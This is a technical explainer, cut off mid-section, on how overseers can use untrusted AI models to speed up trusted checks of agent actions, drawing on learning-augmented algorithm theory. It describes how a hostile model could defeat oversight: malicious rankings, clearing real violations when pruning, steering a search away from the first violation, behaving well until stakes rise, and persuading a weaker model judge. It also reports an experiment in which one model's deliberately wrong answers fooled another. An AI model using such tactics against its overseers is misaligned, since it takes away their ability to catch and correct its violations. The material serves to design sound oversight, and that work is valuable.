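# Using untrusted AI models to speed up trusted verification

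## How a trusted check can use an untrusted model

A trusted verifier is a procedure, program or person whose verdict alone decides what gets accepted. Examples include a program that checks formal proofs and a careful reviewer with a rulebook. Verifiers tend to be slow or expensive, and an AI model can speed them up by suggesting where to look, what to skip, or which argument to test. But the model is untrusted, meaning its output may be wrong in any way, including deliberately. Researchers therefore study what a bad suggestion can and cannot damage.

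Suppose an AI agent has taken 10,000 actions on a company's computers, such as editing files, running scripts and sending network requests. An overseer has a reliable test for whether an action broke the rules, but only has the budget to test 500 actions. Twenty of the actions broke the rules, but the overseer doesn't know how many did or which ones.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on what a program can touch. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user with a request for approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying 7, and the work stopped for a human answer only 3 times. The sandbox's fixed limits account for the drop from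 10,000 to 720, but the further drop to 3 depends on a model's judgement.

### Seeds, pruning and certificates

A *hint* is anything the untrusted model gives the verifier. The important thing about a hint is which decisions still go through the verifier afterwards.

A *seed* is a hint about where to start. The model ranks the 10,000 actions from most to least suspicious, and the overseer tests them in that order. Every verdict comes from the overseer's test, so an action the overseer has not reached has no verdict.

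To *prune* is to leave items unchecked because the model marks them as ones the verifier can skip. Here the model clears 9,500 actions and the overseer tests the other 500 with the verifier, so the verdicts on the 9,500 come from the model alone.

A *certificate* is evidence that the verifier can check without trusting its author. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* explains the idea with sorting. Checking that a list is in order is easy, but confirming that it holds the same numbers as the original is about as hard as sorting it again. If the sorting program also reports which old position each new entry came from, a simple checker can confirm everything in time proportional to the length of the list. The checker rejects a wrong result even if the sorting program is full of bugs. For an agent's action, the certificate might be a formal proof that a script writes only to permitted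 files. The verifier must still approve every action that is accepted, but each check takes less work. This requires someone to state the rule formally, and it is hard to imagine a proof that "the user would have wanted this".

### Truth and cost

*Soundness* means the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. *Completeness* means it accepts a true claim when the model helps honestly. *Coverage* is the share of cases the procedure settles. *Workload* is the total work of checking, and *delay* is how long a given case waits for its verdict.

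Soundness and completeness can come apart completely. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a language model that writes proofs for Rocq, a proof-checking program. If the claim is false, the probability of a valid proof is 0, because the checker rejects whatever the model writes. If the claim is true, the probability is some number p between 0 and 1 that depends on the claim and the model. With p = 0.3 and independent attempts, ten tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Extra attempts buy completeness and leave soundness where it was. (The zero presumes a checker without bugs.)

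A language model used as the verifier cannot guarantee zero errors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which pairs one model as prover with another as verifier, points out that a verifier near the limit of its competence may reject good answers and also miss flawed arguments. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier's verdicts fell nearly to chance.

Computer scientists who study algorithms with predictions use three further terms, which concern cost. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines them for a problem instance I and a prediction ŷ with error η. OPT(I) is the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the instance, and cost(I, ŷ) is the algorithm's expected cost.

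- *Consistency* c: cost(I, ŷ) ≤ c · OPT(I) whenever η = 0.
- *Robustness* r: cost(I, ŷ) ≤ r · OPT(I) for every I and every ŷ.
- *Smoothness*: cost(I, ŷ) ≤ f(η) · OPT(I), where f never decreases as η grows.

An algorithm can be smooth without being robust, since f may grow without limit. Designers often have to give up some robustness to get better consistency.

*Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) gives the simple example of searching a sorted list. Suppose the overseer wants to find the entry for a particular moment in the time-ordered log of 10,000 actions. Ordinary binary search halves the list at each step and needs about 14 comparisons. If a model guesses the position, the overseer can look there first, move outwards in doubling steps until the target lies between two checked entries, and then binary search that interval. This takes at most roughly 2 log₂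 η comparisons, where η is the distance between the guess and the true position. A guess 8 places off needs about 6 comparisons, and the worst possible guess needs about 27.

The overseer ends up at the right entry because each comparison reads the log itself and the log is in order. The figures above don't show this, since consistency, robustness and smoothness don't measure whether an answer is true. A procedure that accepted all 10,000 actions unread would do almost no work under any prediction, and no procedure would beat it if work were the only criterion. The definitions exclude such a procedure only because they assume that the algorithm returns a valid answer.

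### The condition that protects accepted answers

The verifier may use a hint to choose what to do next, but never in place of one of its tests. Every guarantee of correctness depends on this condition.

Seeding preserves the condition. If the overseer tests the 10,000 actions in random order, the first of the twenty violations turns up after about 476 tests on average, and a budget of 500 tests finds one violation on average. A perfect ranking puts all twenty in the first twenty tests. A malicious ranking puts them last, so the first violation would not appear until test 9,981 and the overseer's 500 tests would find nothing. This is a bad result, but the overseer has not accepted any violations, because the 9,500 untested actions are still pending.

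If the same malicious model prunes the actions, it marks 9,500 of them as safe, including all twenty violations. The overseer's test is as reliable as before, but it never runs on the violations, so all twenty go through.

However, seeding gives verdicts on only 500 of the 10,000 actions, or 5%, and a better ranking can't raise that coverage. Seeds help most when a single finding answers the question. If the overseer wants to know whether the agent broke any rule, one test can show that it did if the ranking is good, but showing that it didn't still requires testing all 10,000 actions.

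The overseer can also limit the damage from a bad seed by keeping a *fallback*, meaning the trusted procedure run without hints. *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) describes the standard method for algorithms that receive their whole input at once, which is to run one version with predictions and one without, step by step in parallel, and stop when either finishes. An overseer could likewise alternate between the model's ranking and a random order. Even with a malicious ranking, the overseer would then find the first violation by about test 952 on average, twice the figure for random order alone.

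People prune anyway because coverage is low. In the Codex snapshot, 713 actions went ahead because the reviewing model approved them. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI prunes after the fact when it monitors its internal coding agents, using a model that reads the finished sessions and sends suspicious ones to people.

This can be sensible, because the human check it replaces may be poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among a coding agent's routine requests. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier did much better than a person who clicks "approve" out of habit, but it still missed 116 dangerous commands. The 89% rate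 was also measured on one set of commands, so it does not limit how many the classifier could miss in a different set. An organisation may declare the classifier to be its trusted verifier, but the misses then become failures of soundness.

Pruning can keep the condition if something trusted backs up every decision to skip an item. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give the example of a learned Bloom filter, a compact data structure that answers whether an item belongs to a stored set. A trained model answers first, and a conventional backup filter holds every member the model wrongly rejects, so the structure never misses a member. This works because the designer has the full list of members and can find the model's wrong rejections before anyone uses the filter. An overseer with 10,000 new actions has no such list and would have to sample the skipped ones instead.

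*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) applies the same approach to identifying which rules for AI agents a fixed procedure can check. A panel of language models nominates candidate rules, and only unanimous nominations go forward. A test outside the panel's control then accepts or refuses each one, with no further input from any model. The gate "fails closed", meaning that a failure leads to refusal rather than acceptance.

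### Mistaken and hostile predictors

A hostile predictor uses information about the procedure to put its errors where they do the most harm, while a mistaken predictor makes errors without regard to their consequences.

Average accuracy does not reflect this difference. Suppose a model labels 99% of the 10,000 actions correctly, and the overseer skips whatever it labels safe. If the model's errors are random, each violation has a 1% chance of slipping through, so the overseer misses 0.2 of the twenty violations on average. A hostile model can get all twenty through by mislabeling only those actions, which gives it a higher accuracy of 99.8%.

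Robustness bounds do cover hostile advice. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, write the adversary into the definition. They give each algorithm A two ratios, where σ is the input and φ the advice:

- r = sup over σ, inf over φ, of A(σ, φ) / OPT(σ), for advice that is what it should be;
- w = sup over σ, sup over φ, of A(σ, φ) / OPT(σ), for advice that an adversary picks.

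The paper's simplest case is a skier who must rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. The pair (r, w) gives the skier's worst-case bill as a multiple of the minimum possible, where r assumes the advice is right and w allows any advice. A skier who obeys one bit of advice, "rent" or "buy", gets (1, ∞), because they pay the minimum if the bit is right, but the bill can grow without limit if it wrongly says "rent". A skier who ignores advice and follows the best fixed rule gets (2, 2). Because w covers all possible advice, the bound is the same for an incompetent adviser and a malicious one.

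A randomized algorithm's guarantee can fail when an adversary can watch the algorithm run. *Online Interval Selection with Binary Predictions* (2026) analyses an algorithm that tosses a coin at the start to choose between a naive method and one with a worst-case guarantee. Its expected result is within a finite ratio of the best possible when the inputs are fixed in advance, but that ratio becomes infinite when the inputs can adapt to the actions the algorithm has taken. This suggests that an overseer should draw random tests only after the agent's actions are recorded, though applying the theorem to oversight is an inference. Zhao and colleagues list the broader case, where an algorithm's decisions change the data it later sees, as an open problem.

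Knowing about the verifier may also help a deceiver when the verifier is a language model. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. The count rose to 18 when the experimenters also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The six extra runs could easily be chance, but a correct proof checker would have accepted no wrong answers in either case.

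Systems in use are designed mostly for models that make honest mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes and a misaligned model as separate reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and describes a classifier tuned to honest mistakes and overeager helpfulness. As one defence against persuasion, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. *Not Self-Decidable* explicitly assumes that the agent, though possibly misaligned, does not attack its verifier.

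### Where the ideas come from

Certificates and resource bounds have separate histories. Manuel Blum and his co-authors began publishing a series of papers on program checking in 1988, which included Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker was a fast randomised program that accepted or rejected another program's result with high confidence. During the 1990s, other researchers extended the approach to graph algorithms and compilers.

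*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system can safely run code from a supplier it doesn't trust. The system publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the system checks the proof before running the code. In Necula's fuller account, *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the receiver has to trust only the small proof validator and the soundness of its own policy. Together these make up the *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for the result of the check to be reliable. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes validation fail, and if an altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe.

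The performance bounds are more recent. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit consistency and robustness to two 2018 papers, one by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii on caching and one by Purohit and colleagues that covered ski rental. The field has since spread to data structures, graph problems and auctions. Zhao and colleagues, who searched the literature up to September 2026, do not list the oversight of AI agents among its domains. They also found no proof that any particular language model meets the assumptions of such a theorem in all the cases the theorem covers. A robustness bound does not need that proof, because it holds for any prediction, provided the model's text is first converted into a prediction of the right form. Consistency and smoothness guarantee a saving only when the model's errors are small, and a language model's errors have to be measured case by case.

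## Theorems on seeding and the cost of bad hints

Suppose an agent's log has 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), and the overseer knows that the agent broke a rule at some point. The overseer can restore the system to its state after any step and run a trusted one-hour test on it. The test passes on every state before the first violation and fails on every state from the violation onwards, for example, if the agent copied a password into a public file and nobody ever removed it. An untrusted model reads the log and guesses the step of the first violation, and this guess is called a seed.

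Theorems on algorithms with predictions limit how much a bad guess can worsen an algorithm's performance. Researchers proved them for problems such as searching sorted lists, ski rental and matching, so applying them to an overseer, as this section does throughout, is an inference.

### Searching a log from a guess

Without the model, plain binary search finds the violation in 20 tests.

Suppose the model guesses step 600,000 and the overseer uses the doubling search from the previous section. If state 600,000 fails, the overseer checks the states 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ... steps before it until one passes. If state 600,000 passes, the overseer checks states at the same distances after it until one fails. The overseer then runs a binary search between the last two states checked. *Tree Search With Predictions* (Dinitz and Dong, 2026) traces this doubling search to a 1976 paper by Bentley and Yao.

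If the violation is at step 599,992, eight steps before the guess, the states at the guess and 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps before it all fail. The state 16 steps before it passes, which leaves eight candidates. Finding the violation among them takes 3 more tests, for a total of 9. A violation eight steps after the guess takes 7. In the worst case, the guess is at one end of the log and the violation is near the other. The overseer then uses 1 test on the guess, 20 on the jumps and 19 on the final gap, or 40 in total.

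The overseer can avoid most of that loss by switching to plain binary search on the whole log if five jumps haven't bracketed the violation. The total is then at most 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 tests, and guesses up to 15 steps off still take at most 9. If the model is that close with probability p, the expected number of tests is at most 9p + 26(1 − p), which is below 20 once p exceeds about 35%. The model can therefore reduce the expected number of tests even if most of its guesses are more than 15 steps off.

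The average error matters too, but only through its logarithm. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii show that the average number of tests doubling needs is at most about twice the logarithm of the average error. Guesses that are 100 steps off on average need around 13 tests, and the saving disappears at around 1,000 steps off.

The overseer finds the same step in every one of these cases, because they stop only after testing two neighbouring states and finding that the earlier one passes and the later one fails. The log contains exactly one such pair. The guess affects which other states the overseer tests first.

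This depends on two assumptions. One is that a violation can be detected in every later state. Suppose the agent leaks the password at step 1,000, removes it at step 2,000 and leaks it again at step 900,000. Plain binary search tests the middle state, which passes, and ends up finding the violation at step 900,000. Doubling from a guess near 1,000 finds the one at step 1,000. A hostile model could therefore hide the first violation by guessing 900,000. The overseer would have to check separately that the agent can't undo its violations, or else accept that the search may not have found the first one.

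The other assumption is that the test is reliable. *Two Error Bounds of Imperfect Binary Search* (2017) shows that if each comparison goes the wrong way with probability ε, the expected error in the final position is at most εn for a list of length n. With a 1% error rate, the expected error in this log could be up to about 10,500 steps. A better guess from the model may not fix this. Testing the last two states again takes two hours and would expose most such mistakes if the test's errors are independent.

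### Guesses with more than one peak, and logs with branches

*Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) notes that probability distributions are often more natural in machine learning than single guesses. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to each of steps 262,144 and 786,432, and these odds are exactly right. An overseer who uses only the earlier step as a guess needs 2 tests half the time and 39 the other half. The average is 20.5, slightly worse than ignoring the model. If the overseer tests the two candidate steps directly, they need 2 or 3 tests.

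*Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) uses this two-peak case to show that no single guess can replace the distribution. The method that works, described by Zhao and colleagues, alternates between the median of the predicted distribution and the midpoint of ordinary binary search. Its expected number of tests is on the order of H(p) + max{log η, 0}. H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is 1 bit when there are two equally likely places. The error η is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the true one.

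Finding the target is harder when the record branches like a tree, as it does when an agent starts sub-agents that start others. Dinitz and Dong assume that a test at any node shows which neighbouring node lies towards the target. They prove that no algorithm can find the target on every tree using a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the guess's distance from it.

This is because a tree can have many nodes close to any guess. In a complete binary tree with 2²⁰ leaves, any two leaves are at most 40 links apart, and half of all the leaves are exactly 40 links from whichever leaf the model names. A guess that is 40 links off can therefore leave half a million candidates, whereas a straight log has only 80 other entries within 40 steps of the guess. Guesses help more in trees that resemble a path. For a tree of *pathwidth* k, which measures how far the tree's shape is from a single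 line, Dinitz and Dong give an algorithm that needs on the order of k · log(distance) tests. A long main log with single steps hanging off it has pathwidth 1, so the overseer keeps the full benefit of the guess.

### Running the plain search alongside

The fallback from the previous section, alternating between a seeded run and a plain one until either finishes, takes at most twice as many tests as the shorter run would alone. If the seeded run alone would take a tests and the plain run b tests, the run that finishes first uses min(a, b) tests and the other uses no more than that, so the total is at most 2 · min(a, b). Dinitz and Dong use the same argument to add robustness to their tree search "for free", since their order-of-magnitude bounds omit constant factors such as two.

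The factor of two still matters when each of the overseer's tests takes an hour. The table gives the maximum number of tests for each method on the 2²⁰-step log.

| Method | Guess 8 steps off | Worst guess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain binary search | 20 | 20 |
| Doubling from the guess | 9 | 40 |
| Doubling, abandoned after five jumps | 9 | 26 |
| Doubling and plain search in turn | 18 | 40 |

Alternation does badly here because the overseer knows that plain search takes 20 tests and can set a sensible limit. It is more useful when nobody knows in advance how long either search will take, as in a search for a proof. The split can also be unequal. If the seeded run gets three tests in every four, the total is about 4/3 of the tests the seeded run needs or four times the tests plain search needs, whichever is smaller.

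Alternation fails when the two runs interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of caching, where a computer decides which pages to keep in a small fast memory. A rule that follows predictions and a classical rule will soon leave different pages in memory, so switching between them means fetching pages again, and any guarantee has to count those fetches. They cite one construction, specific to caching, that matches the best possible result when predictions are perfect and otherwise stays within 2H + 2 times the best, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(k − 1) for a memory of k pages. For a memory of 100 pages, the limit is about 12.4 times the best.

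An overseer would face the same problem if testing changed the system under test, for example by restarting a live server. Working on separate copies avoids this. Irreversible steps are worse, because the overseer can't undo the losing run if it has already deleted data or spent money. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two runs doesn't help either, because if there is no limit on the work the seeded run can take, there is no limit on the average.

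### How long to follow a hint before paying for the full check

Sometimes the overseer must commit to the whole trusted check at once. Suppose an outside firm can settle the case by auditing the agent's work, for a fee equal to 100 hours of the overseer's time, payable in advance. The model has also supplied a lead, which is a list of places to look that each take an hour to test. The lead will settle the case after T hours, but nobody knows T. Each hour, the overseer decides whether to continue with the lead or pay for the audit.

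This is the ski-rental problem from the previous section. An hour on the lead is a day's rental at a price of 1, the audit is a pair of skis at a price of B = 100, and T is the length of the season. Someone who knew T would pay min{T, 100}. Now let the model forecast T as well. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, restate a rule by Purohit and colleagues that uses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least B, the skier buys at the start of day λB. If it is lower, the skier waits until day B/λ. (Both round up to a whole day.)

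With λ = 1/2, the overseer begins the audit at the start of hour 50 if the forecast is long and hour 200 if it is short. An overseer who begins the audit at the start of hour t spends t − 1 hours on the lead and 100 hours on the audit.

| Forecast | Audit starts | Cost ratio if the forecast is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours or more | Hour 50 | 149/100 = 1.49 | T = 50: 149/50 = 2.98 |
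| Under 100 hours | Hour 200 | 1 | T ≥ 200: 299/100 = 2.99 |

The general guarantees are 1 + λ for a correct forecast and 1 + 1/λ for any forecast, here 1.5 and 3. In the first bad case, the model forecasts a long search, although the lead would have succeeded in hour 50. The overseer abandons it at the start of that hour and spends 149 instead of 50. In the second, the model forecasts a quick result from a lead that goes nowhere, and the overseer wastes 199 hours before starting the audit.

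Between these extremes, Zhao and colleagues give the bound 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) · OPT), where η is the forecast's error in hours and OPT is the best possible cost. With λ = 1/2 and OPT = 100, an error of 25 hours raises the guarantee from 1.5 to 2, and an error of 75 hours raises it to the limit of 3. An overseer who trusts the model more could set λ = 0.1, which gives 1.1 for a correct forecast and 11 at worst. At λ = 1 both guarantees are 2, so the forecast brings no guaranteed benefit.

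### Why longer advice doesn't help

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule faces this trade-off. If a rule costs at most 1 + (k − 1)/B times the optimum when the advice is right, its worst-case cost is at least 1 + (B − 1)/k times the optimum. For B = 100 and k = 50, these bounds are 1.49 and 2.98.

The proof compares two leads. The first would take 150 hours (B + k), and the overseer receives the best possible advice about it, whether that is one bit or a complete description of the future. The optimum is to pay 100 for the audit immediately, so the overseer may spend at most 149. Following the lead to the end would cost 150, so the overseer must instead pay for the audit at the start of some hour j. The total cost is then j + 99, so j must be at most 50.

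The second lead would succeed in hour j, but up to that hour the overseer has the same advice and sees the same things as before. Their rule is deterministic, so they again pay for the audit at the start of hour j. The cost is j + 99, when j hours would have been enough. The ratio is 1 + 99/j, which is at least 2.98 because j is at most 50. Since this exceeds 1.49, the advice must have been wrong for the second lead, and the rule's worst-case ratio under wrong advice is at least 2.98.

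The argument doesn't depend on the length of the advice. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a rule that achieves both numbers exactly with a single bit, which tells the skier whether the season will be shorter than B days. A model that writes fifty pages on why its lead is promising can't improve the overseer's guarantee beyond what one bit allows, unless the overseer can check some of those pages.

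Randomised rules can do better than deterministic ones. Wei and Zhang prove that a randomised rule whose expected cost is never more than γ times the optimum can't guarantee a ratio below γ · ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)) when the forecast is right. For γ = 3 this bound is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for deterministic rules. For large B, a rule by Purohit and colleagues essentially achieves the bound by drawing the purchase day at random. The bound applies to the average cost and assumes that the length of the season doesn't respond to the draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a random bit is trusted in a way that an advice bit isn't, so the two aren't interchangeable.

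The rule by Purohit and colleagues can also be improved, because the trade-off applies only after a long forecast. After a short one, the overseer could pay for the audit at hour 100 instead of hour 200, which would lower the worst-case ratio from 2.99 to 1.99 and still give a ratio of 1 when the forecast is correct. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) generalizes this by looking for the best pair of guarantees for each possible forecast separately.

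### Problems where bad hints cost little

In ski rental, a rule can gain from good forecasts only if it accepts a worst-case ratio above 2. This tradeoff is less severe in some other problems. *Learning-Augmented Query Policies* (Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which each number is known only to lie within a range until a query reveals it exactly, and queries must be used sparingly.

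Suppose an overseer wants to know which of two leaks came first. Leak A happened between 1:00 and 5:00, leak B happened between 3:00 and 8:00, and a forensic examination of either leak reveals its exact time. If A happened at 4:00 and B at 7:00, examining B is enough, but an overseer who examines A first still has to examine B. For any deterministic rule that doesn't use predictions, an adversary can choose the times so that the overseer makes two queries when one would have been enough. No such rule can therefore guarantee fewer than twice the minimum number of queries.

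With predicted values, Erlebach and colleagues get within 1.5 times the minimum when the predictions are right and within 2 times when they are arbitrarily wrong, which matches the worst case without predictions. These bounds hold for sorting, for finding the smallest element in each of several overlapping sets, and for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points. The researchers also prove that no deterministic rule can improve on 1.5 while keeping the worst case at 2.

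Their work also shows that the choice of error measure matters. Counting wrong predictions is too crude, because in general a single wrong prediction is enough to bring back the lower bound of 2. They instead count how many ends of other ranges lie between each predicted value and the true one. Predicting 6:00 for leak B when the true time is 7:00 counts as zero error, because it doesn't change how B compares with A's range.

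*Warm starts*, where the model supplies a starting point for an exact algorithm, are another mild case. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, must each take one of two cases. Ana needs 4 hours for the first and 7 for the second, and Ben needs 6 and 5. The best assignment takes 9 hours. We can prove this by giving each reviewer and each case a number, so that a reviewer's number plus a case's number never exceeds the hours that reviewer needs for that case. Any assignment then takes at least the sum of all the numbers. With 4 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 0 for both cases, the sum is 9, so no assignment can take less time.

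The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, normally starts with all prices at zero and adjusts them until it finds an assignment whose total equals their sum. *Faster Matchings via Learned Duals* (2021) starts from prices learned on earlier, similar problems. Learned prices may break the rule. For example, a price of 5 for Ana is too high because she can do the first case in 4 hours. A repair step fixes such prices, and then the algorithm runs as usual. It still stops only when the prices are valid and their sum equals the assignment's total, so bad predictions can slow it down but never change that total. In the paper's experiments, the learned prices made the algorithm faster, and the repair took negligible time.

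Learning prices requires some stable structure. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) reports that simple statistics such as the median of past prices fail when the rows of the cost table come in a different order each time. It replaces them with a neural network that captures each problem's own structure, and it constructs valid prices directly instead of repairing invalid ones. It tests tables with up to 16,384 rows, while earlier work had stayed around 1,000.

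The final check can prevent large losses in practice. In *CASP*, Li and Hai (2026) trained models to suggest which parts of an optimisation problem an algorithm could ignore. When the test problems differed from the training problems, following the suggestions unchecked lost up to 26% of the optimum. Using a verifier to check every suggestion first eliminated this loss with the same models.

### When a tiny error loses the whole gain

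Consistency bounds an algorithm's performance only when its predictions are exact, and few predictions are exact. An algorithm is *brittle* if an arbitrarily small prediction error can worsen its performance from the consistency bound to the robustness bound. Benomar and Perchet (2025) prove in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that a well-known optimal rule is brittle.

The problem is to find a target on an infinite line without knowing its direction or distance. The best deterministic method without predictions walks 1 unit one way, returns, walks 2 units the other way, returns, then walks 4 units the first way, and so on. It travels at most 9 times the distance to the target. The rule with predictions scales these trips so that one of them ends at the predicted spot. In its most cautious setting, it travels at most 3 times the distance to the target when the prediction is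 correct, and at most 9 times whatever the prediction.

Suppose the prediction is 1,024 units to the right. If the target is there, the searcher finds it after walking 3,070 units, almost exactly 3 times its distance from the start. If the target is at 1,025, the searcher turns back one unit short of it, walks to a point 2,048 units left of the start, then comes back and reaches the target after 9,215 units in total. The 0.1% error in the prediction raises the distance walked from about 3 times the target's distance to 8.99 times.

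Benomar and Perchet's remedy is to overshoot by a random amount. In one setting of their method, the guarantee for a correct prediction worsens from 3 to 4 and the worst case stays at 9. The expected ratio in the example above is then at most about 4.02. As a related fix, Li and colleagues suggest requiring from the start that the good guarantee hold for every prediction within a small distance ε of the truth.

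These fixes can have a drawback. Benomar and Perchet cite a proof for one-way trading, where a trader converts money at changing prices, that every rule with an optimal trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle. They argue that a brittle rule's robustness bound is its only reliable guarantee in practice. The doubling search of a log avoids this problem because a guess that is one step off adds at most a few tests. But an overseer who picks a rule for having the best consistency and robustness bounds should also check how it performs when hints are neither perfect nor as bad as possible.

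### Safety-critical systems

*The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) adapts the theory for engineers who build cars and aircraft, who already have to combine machine learning with parts that must never fail. It treats robustness as a fixed requirement, so the designer first sets the largest acceptable loss and then gets as much benefit from good predictions as that limit allows.

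The main example is a processor that must finish a job within 10 time units. The job needs at most 8 units of work, and a model predicts 5. Running faster uses more energy, because power grows with the square of the speed. Without the prediction, the sensible choice is a constant speed of 0.8, which meets the deadline even for the longest job. If the processor instead ran at 0.5 based on the prediction, a job needing more than 5 units would miss the deadline.

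Their algorithm runs the processor at a speed of about 0.66 until time 7.6, which is long enough to finish a job of 5 units. If the job is still running, the processor speeds up to 1.25, fast enough to complete all 8 units by the deadline. Compared with ignoring the model, a correct prediction saves 17.8% of the energy, while the worst prediction uses 10% more, which was the limit set in advance. The job meets its deadline either way, because the algorithm always leaves enough time for the longest case.

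They compare the cost with that of a sensible method without predictions, because no algorithm for this problem can guarantee a cost within a finite multiple of what perfect foresight would achieve. That comparison would also suit an overseer, who mostly wants to know whether the hints beat the fallback. Such a limit can make a prediction useless. Their second example pairs a fast classifier that may decline to answer with a slow, reliable one, and the prediction helps only if the designer tolerates an expected running time above 1.618 times the optimum.

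### What the bounds leave out

The theorems above leave out the work of producing the hint. In the log search, a good guess saves 11 tests, but the model may have to read a million steps to produce it. With the five-jump limit and a model that is close with probability p, the expected saving is at least 17p − 6 tests. At p = 0.8 that is 7.6 hours of testing, so the guess is worth getting if it takes less time than that to produce. Zhao and colleagues propose adding a penalty for every call to the model to the total the algorithm tries to minimize. An algorithm that uses predictions can then never exactly match an optimum that uses none. In speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts text for a larger one to check, engineers measure the time spent on both drafting and checking.

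The bounds also take the error as given, but an algorithm's decisions can change its later data, as the previous section described, and Zhao and colleagues note that someone who understands the predictor may manipulate its inputs. The designer also has to fix the trust parameter λ before the error is known. If an overseer instead raised their trust after a run of good hints, this would need its own theorem, and it would give a hostile model a reason to behave well until the stakes are high.

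The algorithms in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) receive a hint at every step, follow it with a fixed probability τ, and otherwise ignore it. The guarantees hold over every stretch of the sequence, so good hints early on don't weaken the protection later. However, in the paper's setting, independent coin tosses determine which hints an adversary can corrupt. A hostile AI model can choose when to give bad hints, so the overseer can rely only on the bound for the case where every hint is bad.

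Guarantees for separate stages don't simply multiply when one stage feeds another. Suppose one model chooses which lead to follow, and a second helps the overseer follow it in at most 1.5 times the shortest possible time for that lead. The best lead would take 10 hours, but the first model picks one that takes at least 200. The overseer then spends up to 300 hours, 30 times what was necessary, even though the second stage meets its guarantee. Zhao and colleagues show that bounding the whole chain also requires a number for each link that limits how much harder one stage can make the next stage's problem. Here that number is 20, and it can't be worked out from either stage's guarantee. If the stages' times add up to the total, and their separate optima sum to no more than the optimum for the whole, then the whole chain's ratio of actual to optimal time is no worse than that of the worst stage,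 as long as each stage's guarantee holds whatever happened before it.

Language models add a further difficulty because their output is text, which must be converted into a form the algorithm can use. This is easy for the log search. A short program reads a step number from the reply, or uses the middle of the log if it finds none, so the limit of 26 tests holds for any reply. The model's accuracy may still change with the wording of the prompt or the next version of the model. Its stated confidence isn't a safe basis for choosing λ, since Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability a model assigns to its text need not match the chance that the text is correct. Other replies are harder to convert. For example, "The agent seemed evasive around the database migration" might be a useful hint, but it has no measurable distance from the truth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the existing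 guarantees don't carry over to such output without a new model of the problem and a new proof, which would also have to cover conversion errors.

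## Theorems on pruning and the loss of coverage

In the log search and the ski-rental problem, a bad hint adds hours to the overseer's work, but the final answer still comes from the overseer's own tests. Pruning removes this protection. If the model wrongly clears an action and the overseer skips it, no later step corrects the mistake.

Suppose the model wrongly clears a share m of the violations, and the overseer's test misses a share v of the violations it runs on. Together they miss a share m + (1 − m)v of all violations. With m = 5% and v = 1%, they miss 5.95%, and a perfect test would only reduce this to 5%. The same formula applies wherever a model selects which cases get the full check, including breast-screening trials in which a model sets how many radiologists read a scan.

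These losses can be large. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares ways of screening 1,131 records for a literature review, 316 of them eligible. Two runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received the records in files, kept 42–45% of the records and recovered about 82–83% of the eligible ones, so each run discarded about 55 eligible papers. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it kept fewer and recovered only 66.8% of the eligible ones. Two human workflows did about as well as the better GPT-5.4 runs, and no workflow found all 316.

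An overseer can do better by skipping an item only when something other than the model's opinion supports the decision.

### Dropping a branch only when a bound rules it out

Suppose an overseer has 10 hours left for auditing and four further audits to choose from. Each audit has a score for how much risk it would remove.

| Audit | Hours | Score | Score per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40 | 10 |
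| B | 7 | 42 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 12 | 4 |

There are 16 possible sets of audits. *Branch and bound*, a standard optimisation method, divides them into groups called branches. It drops a branch when even an optimistic estimate of the branch's best set is worse than a set already found.

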